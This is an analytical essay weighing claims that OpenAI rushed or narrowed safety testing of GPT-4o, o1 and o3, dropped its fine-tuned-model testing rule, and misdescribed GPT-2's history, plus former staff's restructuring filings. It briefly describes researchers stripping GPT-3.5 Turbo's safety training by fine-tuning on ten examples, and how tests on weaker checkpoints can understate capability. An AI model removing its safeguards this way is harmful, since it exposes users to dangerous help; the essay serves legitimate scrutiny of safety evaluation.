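OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the version in force at the time, covered four areas of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting on their own. OpenAI promised to score each model in each area as low, medium, high or critical, and to deploy only models that scored medium or below with their safeguards in place. It promised to run the tests "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change". The Safety Advisory Group would review the evidence, but OpenAI's leaders would make the final decision and could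 do so without the group.

This text sets no minimum number of days for the tests or the group's review. It does require OpenAI to have a score before releasing a model, because otherwise nobody could say that the model was at medium or below.

The Post made the framework sound more demanding than it was. It reported that the framework called for evaluators with doctorates in biology, and for outside auditors if the risks were high enough. The biologists appear only in a sample scorecard that OpenAI labelled as illustrative. OpenAI did promise independent audits, but on a schedule that its Safety Advisory Group would set, or when its leaders or board asked for them.

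OpenAI had also promised the White House in July 2023 that its own staff and outsiders would test its models before release. That pledge set no minimum duration either. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outsiders red teamed GPT-4o (tried to make it misbehave), starting in early March. That probably satisfies the pledge. METR and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released the text version, but OpenAI had not promised that those two groups would test it before release.

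### An admission from the Preparedness team

OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but recognized the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests to meet the White House commitments and had held back some multimedia features while safety work continued. She also said the company had committed to allowing more time in future.

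The Post also spoke to a representative of the Preparedness team, which ran the tests. He was also anonymous, but he was defending the company. He said that the team had completed the evaluations in a single week, which was enough time, and that he did not think it had cut corners on the tests. But he acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it". He said that the team's reaction afterwards had been "Let's not do it again", and that it was rethinking its whole approach.

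He gave details that the complainants had left out. In April he had agreed with Murati and other leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the new one produced alarming results. His team held dry runs in the weeks before the launch and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

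The fallback plan makes the party look less damning. If OpenAI had a tested version in reserve, it could reasonably expect to launch something on 13 May whatever the final tests found. Withdrawing the new version at that point would still have been awkward, and the people running the tests must have known that.

The representative's concession is stronger evidence than another anonymous complaint would have been, because people defending their own work seldom volunteer faults that don't exist. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an unhappy colleague would call the tests rushed 60% of the time if they were rushed and 30% of the time if they weren't. A complaint from that colleague doubles the odds that the tests were rushed. Now suppose a member of the testing team, speaking for the company, would admit that the tests were squeezed into a week 30% of the time if they were and 1% of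 the time if they weren't. His admission multiplies the odds by 30.

This reasoning applies only to what he conceded. His statement that a week was sufficient deserves much less weight, because it favours both his employer and his own team. He was at least in a position to know, and it isn't clear that the Post's other sources were.

### Unfinished tests and a disputed score

Fortune's article contains two more serious allegations. The first is that testing "was not entirely concluded or verified" by launch, although the safety team's preliminary view was that GPT-4o was safe. This contradicts the Preparedness representative, who said the team had completed its tests.

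The system card doesn't settle the disagreement. OpenAI published it on 8 August, almost three months after the launch and after the Post's article had appeared. In it, OpenAI says that staff ran evaluations throughout training and made "a final sweep before model launch", but gives no dates for the sweep. Some of the work described was clearly not done in that week in May. The red teaming continued until late June, and a study of the voice feature's persuasiveness surveyed more than 3,800 people and questioned them again a week later. OpenAI had held back the voice feature, among other features, so finishing that study later broke no rule. But because the card includes later work, a test's appearance in it is not evidence that staff had finished the test by 13 May.

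The second allegation is that a safety researcher later found that GPT-4o might be a high risk for persuasion. If it was, OpenAI had released a model that its framework prohibited it from releasing, which would be a much clearer breach than rushed testing. OpenAI told Kahn and colleagues that it had followed "a deliberate and empirical safety process" and that the model's rating was medium. It said that the higher ratings came from a methodological flaw in tests run after the launch, and that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely.

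OpenAI therefore admits that the higher ratings existed and disputes only what they meant. Its published results support its account. Articles and chatbots produced by GPT-4o were no more persuasive overall than professional human writing, though they did better in three of twelve comparisons. The Safety Advisory Group recommended a rating of "borderline medium", far below high, which the framework defined as the persuasive power of a "country-wide change agent". However, the card doesn't describe the later tests or the flaw, so outsiders can't check OpenAI's claim that the flaw explains the higher scores.

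GPT-4o was rated low in the other three areas, by a wide margin. It failed all 100 attempts at tasks that involved copying itself and acquiring resources, and it solved 1% of professional-level hacking challenges. METR later found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the abilities it measured. These results suggest that the rushed testing did little harm on this occasion, but they don't show that a week would be long enough to catch a dangerous model.

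### From months to days

The Financial Times published its report on 11 April 2025, when OpenAI was about to release o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a news item on Investing.com. They said staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate models, and that testing had become less thorough. One source called this "reckless". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* describes that source as a current tester, but the person may not be an employee, since outside groups also test OpenAI's models. An outside tester might know little about the company's internal tests.

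The best-known named critic was Daniel Kokotajlo, who complained that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do. He had left OpenAI a year earlier, so he did not witness the testing of o3. The newspaper also quoted Steven Adler, whose complaint was about a separate rule on testing fine-tuned models.

Many outlets repeated the story, including Chivers (2025) in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, but they relied on the same eight people. METR, which is independent and spoke on the record, provides better support. It wrote that OpenAI had given it an earlier version of the model a week before GPT-4.5's release in February 2025, and noted that OpenAI's system card said the same. METR's work on o3 lasted 15 days, according to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, a smaller model released with it. "Days" is therefore accurate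 for at least one important outside tester, though METR had more time with o3 than the "less than a week" that some reports suggested.

The claim that testing used to take months is less solid. The Financial Times compared the new schedule with six months of testing for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before release, and they tested early versions and versions with unfinished safeguards. The report dates internal adversarial testing of the launch version to 10 March 2023, four days before OpenAI released it. The comparison therefore sets months of work on many versions against days of access to a nearly finished model. If testing of early versions is also counted for GPT-4o, that model had about ten weeks of outside testing before its launch, which is still a large cut from six months but not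 a cut to days.

The sources had a good argument for longer testing. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, one person told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A team with a week would presumably have missed them.

OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested models thoroughly and mitigated their catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could reasonably explain some of the reduction in testing time, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, but it helps less with dangers nobody has yet written a test for. Heidecke's statement and the tester's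 description of the practice as "reckless" are both judgements, which a log of the tests could not disprove.

City AM also reported that some researchers said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons. The strong version of this claim is hard to reconcile with the o3 card, which describes four sets of biology tests and warns that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

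OpenAI replaced its framework on 15 April, four days after the article, and the next day released o3, the first model under the new version. Anyone alleging that the release of o3 broke the framework would have to cite the new text, even though much of the testing took place under the old one.

### Testing one version and releasing another

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI sometimes ran its safety tests on earlier "checkpoints", which are versions of a model saved during training, rather than on the version it released. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

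Readers don't have to rely on the former employee for this, because OpenAI's own documents confirm it.

| Model | Tested on an earlier version | Tested on the released version or a launch candidate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Red teaming by outside experts | Internal adversarial testing |
| o1 (December 2024) | Preparedness evaluations and external red teaming | Tests of harmful content and jailbreaks |
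| o3-mini (January 2025) | Red teaming and two persuasion studies | All other evaluations |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR's evaluation and tests during training | A final automated sweep |

The most troubling case is o1, because OpenAI ran its tests for catastrophic risks on an earlier version of the model. OpenAI (2024) discloses this in the "Scope of testing" section of the o1 system card. It says that the later changes were small improvements in following instructions and formats, and that it had judged that the earlier results still applied.

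That section was not in the card when OpenAI first published it. In its place, OpenAI warned only that exact performance numbers for the model in use "may vary slightly". Readers noticed that o1 did worse than its preview version on some tests. Here too, a current OpenAI employee then conceded the central fact while defending the product. Posting under the name Roon, he explained that staff had run the Preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint "that does not follow instructions as well", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. He added that he wasn't sure why the company hadn't communicated this better.

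He meant to reassure people that o1 was better than its scores, but underestimating a model is the worse error in a safety test. A model that follows instructions poorly may fail a dangerous task that it has the knowledge to complete, so the tests could have understated what the released model could do. Mowshowitz objected to this and asked OpenAI which results applied to the final model, but got no substantive answer in the two days before he published.

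Testing an earlier version can be reasonable. If that version falls far short of the high threshold, a slightly better successor will very probably fall short too, and testers may learn more from a month with an early version than from two days with the final one. The practice becomes dangerous when a model is close to the threshold or improves a lot at the end of its training. Under the framework, OpenAI itself decided whether a late change was a "non-trivial" gain in capability. It decided that the change to o1 was trivial, and has published little that would let anyone check that judgment.

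OpenAI's practice seems to have improved afterwards. For the *o3-mini system card*, staff ran every test on the final model except the red teaming and two studies with human participants. By the time of o3, they were repeating the automated tests on the launch candidates.

### Rushed, incomplete or skipped

OpenAI almost certainly rushed the final tests of GPT-4o. A company representative called the schedule squeezed, and a spokeswoman promised more time in future. The evidence that OpenAI generally gave testers less time by 2025 is good but weaker, since the company acknowledged shorter timeframes but attributed them to efficiency. Neither finding is evidence of a broken commitment in itself.

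The claim that testing of GPT-4o was incomplete at launch is plausible but unproven. Fortune reported this, but the Preparedness representative denies it. Even if Fortune is right, OpenAI might have kept to its framework, which required a score of medium or below but did not require staff to verify every result before assigning the score.

Nobody has publicly identified a required test of GPT-4o or o3 that OpenAI skipped altogether. The closest case is o1, because staff did not repeat the Preparedness evaluations on the released model. That counts as skipping them only if the framework required a repeat, which depends on how much o1 had changed since the earlier evaluations.

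OpenAI could resolve most of this from its own files. In its 2023 framework, it promised to document its reports and decisions and make them visible to the board and, with redactions, to staff. So there should be a record of when the Safety Advisory Group received GPT-4o's results and which tests were still running. If that record includes a full set of scores from before 13 May, Fortune's source was wrong that the testing was unfinished.

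## Steven Adler and the unlisted change to OpenAI's testing rules

Anyone can check Steven Adler's claim about OpenAI's testing rules against public documents. On 15 April 2025, the day OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework, Adler wrote on X that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and had left this out of its list of changes. OpenAI has published both versions of the framework, and the list is an appendix to the new one.

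Adler worked at OpenAI for four years and left in late 2024, according to Fortune (2025). He led the company's "dangerous capability" testing, as he wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025). So he knew the subject well, but he left more than three months before the new framework came out.

### Why a fine-tuned model can be more dangerous

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on its own contracts to make it better at drafting them. Fine-tuning can also make a model more dangerous in two ways.

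Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes an experiment in which researchers overcame the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, with ten examples and for less than $0.20. They used a fine-tuning service that OpenAI offered to the public, so they didn't need a copy of the model. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also remove a model's safety training, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025).

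Fine-tuning can also make the model better at a dangerous task. In a hypothetical example, the version a company sells completes 20% of a set of risky biology tasks because it refuses most of them. The model completes 45% after the company removes the refusals, and 70% after it is also trained on specialist data. If the company considers a model dangerous at 60%, only the test after the specialist training would show the danger.

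### Comparing the documents

The check takes three steps.

1. Find the old rule. In the December 2023 framework, OpenAI wrote that it would run its evaluations on base models and "also on fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". It made no exception for models that it planned to keep on its own servers. It had explained the reason a few pages earlier: fine-tuning may bring out more of a model's abilities, and OpenAI wanted to test the worst case it knew of.
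2. Find the matching passage in the new text. In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it should tailor its tests to the access it expected people to have, and gave the example of "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can fine-tune the model on their own computers.
3. Read the list of changes. It has twelve items, and none mentions fine-tuning. In the closest one, the sixth, OpenAI said that it was providing "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities and that it would "consider a range of techniques".

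Adler was right on both points, though OpenAI narrowed the requirement rather than abolishing it. The new text still calls for fine-tuning when the company releases a model's weights, so Goldman and Kahn slightly overstated the change when they reported that the framework "no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models".

OpenAI also kept part of the old rule's purpose. It still promises to test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and it accepts that it may have to build a separate variant to do so. In the invented example, OpenAI would still run the test that gives 45%, but it would have to run the one that gives 70% only if it was going to release the weights.

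There is good evidence that OpenAI has kept the narrower promise at least once. When it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, its staff fine-tuned the model as a malicious actor might, to see whether it could reach the High capability level. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, although OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days.

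The change is easy to defend on practical grounds. Outsiders can't fine-tune a model whose weights they don't have, except through a service like the one in the GPT-3.5 experiment. If OpenAI starts to offer such a service for an existing model, the new framework can apply to that model again, but only if offering it makes the earlier safety report "no longer reasonably applicable". Fine-tuning is also expensive, and OpenAI called the work on gpt-oss "resource-intensive". But thieves can steal weights, and people often find better ways to use a model after its release. Testing a fine-tuned version gives the company some margin of safety against both. Either way, OpenAI now promises less testing of the models whose weights it keeps private, which are its most capable ones.

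### Whether the change was "quiet"

Adler accused OpenAI of cutting its commitments "quietly". He is right in the sense that OpenAI did not announce this change, since its list of changes omits it. But the omission is very weak evidence that OpenAI hoped nobody would notice.

OpenAI introduced the list with the words "Key changes include", so it did not present the list as complete. It also included several changes that made the company look worse. One item reads "Deprioritize safety drills", although the 2023 framework had called for such drills at least once a year. Two others cover the removal of persuasion from the framework and the possibility of adjusting safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Those two drew most of the criticism that Goldman and Kahn collected from outside experts. If OpenAI had been trying to hide its retreats, it would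 probably have left those two out first.

Comparing the 2023 and 2025 texts also reveals other unlisted changes. In 2023 OpenAI said that its Preparedness team would send a monthly report to the company's leaders and board, and that it would repeat its evaluations whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. Both promises are missing from the 2025 text, and the list of changes doesn't include their removal. This makes it less likely that OpenAI singled out fine-tuning for concealment. But a reader who relied on the list would have missed at least three reductions, including the fine-tuning change.

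Item six is harder to excuse than a plain omission because it covers the passage in which OpenAI narrowed the fine-tuning rule, yet someone who read only the list would think that OpenAI had explained its methods more fully. Whoever wrote the list may have believed that. The new passage is longer and more detailed than the old one, and a writer who saw the whole section as an improvement might not have thought of one lost requirement as a separate change.

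Goldman and Kahn quote no reply from OpenAI to Adler's point. They also quote his praise, which people who cite him often leave out: "I'm overall happy to see the Preparedness Framework updated." He added that the update had probably taken a lot of work and that OpenAI wasn't strictly required to make it. So he objected to one change and how OpenAI had presented it, but not to the new framework as a whole.

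### Had OpenAI followed the old rule?

Adler had already raised the more serious question of whether OpenAI had done the fine-tuned testing while the 2023 rule was in force. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he wrote that OpenAI was the only company to have promised tests of task-specific versions, and called its vision "truly laudable and great". But after reviewing public reports, he said it was "not clear" that OpenAI was following through.

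The Financial Times made a similar argument in its April 2025 article on testing time. It cited OpenAI's report on o3-mini, a small reasoning model released that January, in which OpenAI said that GPT-4o, an older model, could do a certain biological task only after fine-tuning. OpenAI had not published results for fine-tuned versions of the newer o1 or o3-mini. The newspaper concluded that OpenAI had done such testing only in a limited way. Adler was more careful, telling the paper that the public deserved to know if OpenAI was not keeping its commitment.

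Adler's caution was justified. OpenAI had promised to run the tests but not to publish each score, so it could have fine-tuned o1, found nothing alarming and left the result out of its report. AI companies' published results are often too vague to inform policy, according to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025). *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* says that companies share too little for outsiders to tell how badly the companies are underestimating their models.

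OpenAI told the Financial Times that there was no agreed way to apply methods such as fine-tuning, and that it was confident its own methods were the best it could manage and its reports were transparent about them. This was a reasonable point about how to run the tests, but it did not address whether OpenAI had run them on its newest models. Confirming that it had would have ended the argument, and OpenAI had every reason to do so if it could. I therefore think it more likely than not that the company had not done the full fine-tuned testing of o1 and o3-mini, but I can't put it more strongly without a test log.

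OpenAI could also argue that it didn't have to run a new fine-tuned test, since the 2023 framework let it decide which changes to a model were trivial. That defence would be weak for o3-mini, because OpenAI wrote in its report on the model that it was the first to reach Medium risk for autonomy (the ability to act on its own). Reaching a new risk level is clearly a non-trivial change.

If OpenAI did skip the tests, it broke the 2023 framework, even though it later changed the rule. Skipping them would not break the new rule for later releases, starting with o3, whose weights OpenAI kept private. OpenAI relaxed the rule four days after a newspaper asked about it, but the draft was probably well advanced before the article appeared, since a company is unlikely to rewrite a 21-page policy in four days.

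### Brundage and the history of GPT-2

Six weeks before Adler's post, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to part of a company blog post called "How we think about safety and alignment". Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported that Brundage praised most of the post but thought it rewrote the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way".

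OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019 and at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse. In the 2025 post, the company described this as the approach of people who expected AGI to arrive in one sudden jump and so treated existing systems with "outsized caution". It said it now saw AGI as one point in a series of gradually improving systems, and preferred to release models and learn from how people used them, which it calls iterative deployment.

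Brundage, who took part in the discussions about the release, replied that it had been "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. He also said none of the caution was based on the idea of a sudden jump to AGI.

Public records from 2019 mostly support him. Six months after the announcement, OpenAI published a follow-up that shared lessons from the staged release and said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said it held back the full model because people might use such models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". This reason concerned misuse of the existing model and did not mention sudden AGI.

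But "100%" is too strong. MIT Technology Review reported in 2019 that OpenAI had switched in May, a few months after the announcement, from withholding the full code to what it called a "staged release". The release was partly gradual from the start, since OpenAI had put out a smaller version in February, but the company seems to have settled on the full plan later. Its published reasons also can't show what everyone in the discussions believed. Some of Brundage's colleagues may have been cautious because they expected a sudden jump, even if nobody wrote that in the announcement.

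Brundage also said it felt as if OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which people would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they could slow a release. He presented this as an impression. It is a fair worry about where the post's argument could lead, but it is not evidence of what OpenAI intended. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

His complaint is about OpenAI's account of its own history, which commits the company to nothing, so it does not concern a broken promise. It is also harder to settle than Adler's, because people can read the same records from 2019 and disagree about whether OpenAI was being excessively cautious. Adler's complaint leaves little room to disagree, since anyone can check whether the word "finetuning" appears in a list of twelve items.

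Two sources quote the same passage of the blog post differently. Nolan quotes "outsized caution", while Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". OpenAI probably edited the post after publishing it. The meaning is nearly the same, but the difference is a good reason to save a dated copy of any company text before relying on it. This will matter again when OpenAI finishes the framework rewrite it announced in August 2026.

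### What inside experience adds

The old fine-tuning rule is half a sentence on page 13 of a 27-page document. An outsider comparing the two versions could easily have missed it and focused on the change to persuasion, which OpenAI had listed and the press had noticed. Adler had run this kind of testing, so he knew the rule governed some of the most expensive work in the framework. He had also signed a court filing by former staff in the dispute over OpenAI's restructuring, and a sceptic might call him partisan for that, but anyone can check his claim against the two texts without trusting him.

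People who worked on a rule may also know why it existed. A commenter on Adler's post about fine-tuned testing, who had been on a team that helped start such evaluations in 2022, recalled warning colleagues that the whole effort would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning became an important part of it. The commenter wrote that everyone had agreed they would eventually make it one. This is one person's memory of a conversation, but it fits the reason OpenAI published in 2023 and helps explain why a former tester would care about a change that most readers would consider a technicality.

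Neither Adler nor Brundage can say from his time at OpenAI why the list of changes left out fine-tuning. Adler had left before OpenAI published the list, and he has not described any conversation about it, so he is in much the same position as any other reader. Brundage was at OpenAI in 2019, which makes him a good witness to how it released GPT-2, but he had left before it published the 2025 post.

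OpenAI should have a written case for the change, because the 2023 framework required any team proposing a policy change to send one to the Safety Advisory Group, with the new wording and the evidence for and against. If that case discusses the loss of the fine-tuning rule, the people who approved the new text knew they were removing it, and someone then left the removal out of the public list of changes. If it doesn't, they may not have noticed the removal themselves.

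## Collective claims by former staff in the dispute over OpenAI's restructuring

In April 2025, former OpenAI employees signed two documents opposing a plan to restructure the company. Twelve signed an amicus brief, a filing that gives a court the views of people who are not parties to the lawsuit. Ten signed an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and five people signed both. These documents are weaker evidence of broken safety commitments than the number of signatures suggests, because most of what the signatories wrote concerns who should control OpenAI, and at least one of the safety failures they listed came to light after all of them had left.

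### The restructuring plan and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, put the nonprofit's board in control of it, and capped the profits investors could take. In December 2024 it announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against the interests of shareholders. The nonprofit would hold shares in the corporation and fund charitable work in areas such as health care and education, but would no longer control the business.

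The plan mattered for safety because the nonprofit's directors had a legal duty to put the mission first. They could in principle stop a launch that investors wanted, or dismiss the chief executive, as they did in November 2023. Directors of a public benefit corporation would also have to consider what a delay would cost the shareholders.

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, a year and a half after launching his own for-profit AI company, xAI. He accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning the founding mission and profiting from it, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted both men removed, and if he had won, OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay up to $150 billion into the nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026).

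### What the twelve said they had been told

Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the brief on 11 April 2025. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, lists the signatories as Kokotajlo, Adler, Campbell, Hilton, Markov, Saunders and Wainwright, along with Jeffrey Wu, Girish Sastry, Richard Ngo, Gretchen Krueger and Neil Chowdhury. Most had worked in safety, alignment or policy. They were at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*.

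Their main complaint was that OpenAI had presented nonprofit control as essential to its mission and now meant to give it up. They said the company had used that control to recruit people who worried about safety, some of whom turned down offers from Google or Anthropic. They also said that at an all-hands meeting in late 2020, Altman stressed that the nonprofit's oversight would keep safety ahead of short-term profit (Firstpost, *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit*, 2025).

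These statements differ a lot in how far anyone could check them.

| Statement in the brief | Kind | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman stressed the importance of nonprofit oversight at a meeting in late 2020 | First-hand recollection | A recording or notes of the meeting |
| Recruiters used nonprofit control to attract people worried about safety | First-hand recollection | Recruiting emails |
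| Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the nonprofit controlled the business | Quotation | The transcript |
| OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing and help a rival in certain circumstances | Quotation | The charter |
| The restructuring would breach the trust of employees and donors | Legal and moral opinion | Argument only |
| Shareholders would push OpenAI to race, "potentially cutting corners on safety" | Prediction | OpenAI's later conduct |

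Not all twelve could have heard what Altman said in late 2020. Hilton, Krueger and Sastry worked at OpenAI throughout that year, and Adler joined during it, but Kokotajlo didn't join until 2022. Even an exact account of the meeting wouldn't establish that OpenAI had broken a commitment, since Altman was describing its structure at the time. But it would show that he thought the structure mattered for safety, which makes the later plan to restructure harder to defend.

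The clearest safety commitment cited in the brief comes from OpenAI's charter. It says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The purpose was to avoid a race in which nobody had time for precautions. The former employees argued that OpenAI could no longer make this promise credibly once shareholders had more power, because shareholders would want it to catch up. They did not allege that OpenAI had broken the promise. Their point about incentives seems right, but the clause was already very hard to enforce, because OpenAI decides which rivals are "value-aligned" and could always say that none are.

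Markov attached his own three-page declaration. It accused Altman of lying about the exit agreements and called the charter a "smoke screen", meant to attract idealistic staff while "providing no real check" on OpenAI's growth. His reasoning was that Altman had lied about one important matter and so was probably lying about others, including how sincerely OpenAI held to the charter. A proven lie does make a second one more likely, but Markov offered no separate evidence of what OpenAI's leaders intended when they wrote the charter in 2018.

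The twelve's reported statements don't identify any test that OpenAI skipped or any model it released without approval. It would be unfair to hold this against them, because they were writing to a court about a charity's legal duties. But without such specifics, people should not cite the brief as twelve experts' testimony that OpenAI broke its safety framework.

The court never weighed their recollections. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief when she ruled on motions to dismiss the case, writing in a footnote that it contained "factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal issues. At that stage a judge assumes the complaint's facts are true and asks whether they amount to a valid claim, so evidence about the facts is of little use. She did not find that the former employees were wrong, but her refusal meant nobody cross-examined them on the brief. Only Campbell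 is known to have testified at the trial a year later, when she described the GPT-4 tests in India.

### The letter and the "OpenAI Files"

Less than two weeks after the brief, a larger group published *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter asking the two attorneys general to stop the restructuring. The signatories included law professors, Nobel laureates, campaign groups and the ten former OpenAI employees. The letter consists mostly of legal argument and quotations from OpenAI's documents, including its articles of incorporation. The signatories listed six safeguards at stake, including the cap on investors' profits, the board's legal duty to the mission and the charter's promise to assist a rival.

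AP News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion* (2025) described the former employees as concerned about what would happen if OpenAI succeeded in building AI that outperforms humans. That concern is about the future, but in one passage of the letter they also accuse OpenAI of past failures. They list six complaints about its record to rebut the idea that humanity would be better off if OpenAI built AGI first. Two concern its lobbying and Altman's plans for computing infrastructure abroad, and the other four appear below. The letter gives the years each of the ten former employees worked at OpenAI, so readers can count how many were there at the time.

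| Complaint | Period | Former employees who were at OpenAI then |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI "reneged" on its promise of 20% of its computing power | July 2023 to May 2024 | Seven or eight |
| It rushed safety testing to meet a release date | May 2024, if this refers to GPT-4o | At most six |
| Its testing had reportedly become less thorough | By April 2025 | None |
| It coerced leavers into non-disparagement agreements | Until May 2024 | Up to ten, from their own exit papers |

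These numbers are upper limits, because someone who was at the company did not necessarily see the event. Page Hedley, the first name on the letter, left in 2018, before OpenAI had a for-profit subsidiary. The signatories supported each complaint with a footnote and did not present themselves as witnesses to the testing. Their complaints about testing match the newspaper reports described earlier. The statement about exit agreements is different, because many of the ten probably received those agreements themselves.

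The complaint about computing power goes further than the evidence. The signatories said flatly that OpenAI had broken a promise to give "20% of its computing resources" to one team. They left out that the pledge covered only computing power secured by July 2023, and that OpenAI promised it to a research problem. Both details help OpenAI's defence.

In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published a report, the "OpenAI Files". The groups described it as the "most comprehensive collection to date" of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture (Fortune, 2025). Tech Oversight Project (2025) said the report drew on more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees, and described "multiple failures to live up to past safety commitments".

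A compilation like this helps readers find evidence and can reveal a pattern that one article wouldn't show. But a claim taken from a newspaper is no better supported in the compilation than it was in the newspaper. The publishers were also campaigning for OpenAI to keep its profit caps and strengthen its oversight, so they had little reason to look for cases in which the company had kept its promises. Each entry is therefore best judged by its original source, and the total of 200 isn't a useful measure of the evidence.

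### How many witnesses there are

Four of the twelve people who signed the brief had also signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* under their own names in June 2024: Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright. The overlap could be as high as ten, because six other current or former OpenAI employees signed the 2024 letter anonymously and may also have signed the brief.

Five of the signatories also signed the letter to the attorneys general: Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry. Hilton and Kokotajlo signed all three documents. The three documents carry 27 named signatures from 18 former OpenAI employees. Including the anonymous signatures brings the total to 33, from between 18 and 24 people. Counting signatures rather than people could therefore make the number of critics seem nearly twice as large as it is.

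Removing the duplicates still doesn't give the number of independent witnesses, because several people may have learned of an event from the same source. As a hypothetical example, suppose one former employee's report of a skipped test doubles the odds that OpenAI skipped it. If twelve people each discovered this for themselves, their reports would multiply the odds by 4,096 (2¹²). If all twelve heard it from the same two colleagues, their reports would multiply the odds by about 4. If they had all read it in one newspaper article, their signatures would add almost no evidence beyond the article itself.

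A joint document makes it harder to tell which of these situations applies. Lessig filed one text for twelve people, and a signature on it doesn't show which sentences the signatory could personally vouch for. Adler ran dangerous-capability tests and Kokotajlo forecast AI progress, so they would have known about different things. Twelve separate statements, each limited to what that person had seen, would have been much stronger evidence, but they would also have taken much more work and been riskier for people bound by confidentiality agreements.

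The signatures are stronger evidence about recruitment. The twelve signatories joined in different years and presumably spoke to different recruiters and managers. If most of them remember hearing that nonprofit control would protect safety, one careless recruiter probably didn't invent the idea. Their memories may have converged while they prepared the brief together, but several of them did experience recruitment separately. I think OpenAI very likely used this argument regularly to recruit people, especially since its own public documents also made it.

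The three documents also depend on one another. *Not for Private Gain* cites the amicus filing in a footnote. Five of the letter's signatories had also signed the filing, and Lessig, who filed it, signed the letter. The Tech Oversight Project, which co-published the "OpenAI Files", signed the letter too. This overlap isn't improper, but someone who found the same complaint in all three documents might count it three times.

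The same caution applies to signatures in OpenAI's favour. Nearly all its staff signed the letter asking for Altman's return in 2023, and OpenAI's lawyers later described this as an outpouring of support for him. An anonymous former employee who signed it told Obsolete that people had "millions of dollars on the line" in a pending share sale, and that many signed because they thought the company would otherwise die. This is one person's account, but Campbell gave a similar reason for signing. The letter is therefore weak evidence of whether Altman had been honest with the board.

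### OpenAI's replies and the charge of helping a competitor

OpenAI did not comment directly on the brief's allegations about Altman. It told Goldman that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere", that its mission would stay the same, and that it was adopting the same structure as xAI and Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". Anthropic is indeed a public benefit corporation, but it had not recruited people by promising that a nonprofit would be in control, as the former employees complained OpenAI had. They also objected to the nonprofit losing control, which OpenAI did not address by saying that the nonprofit would survive.

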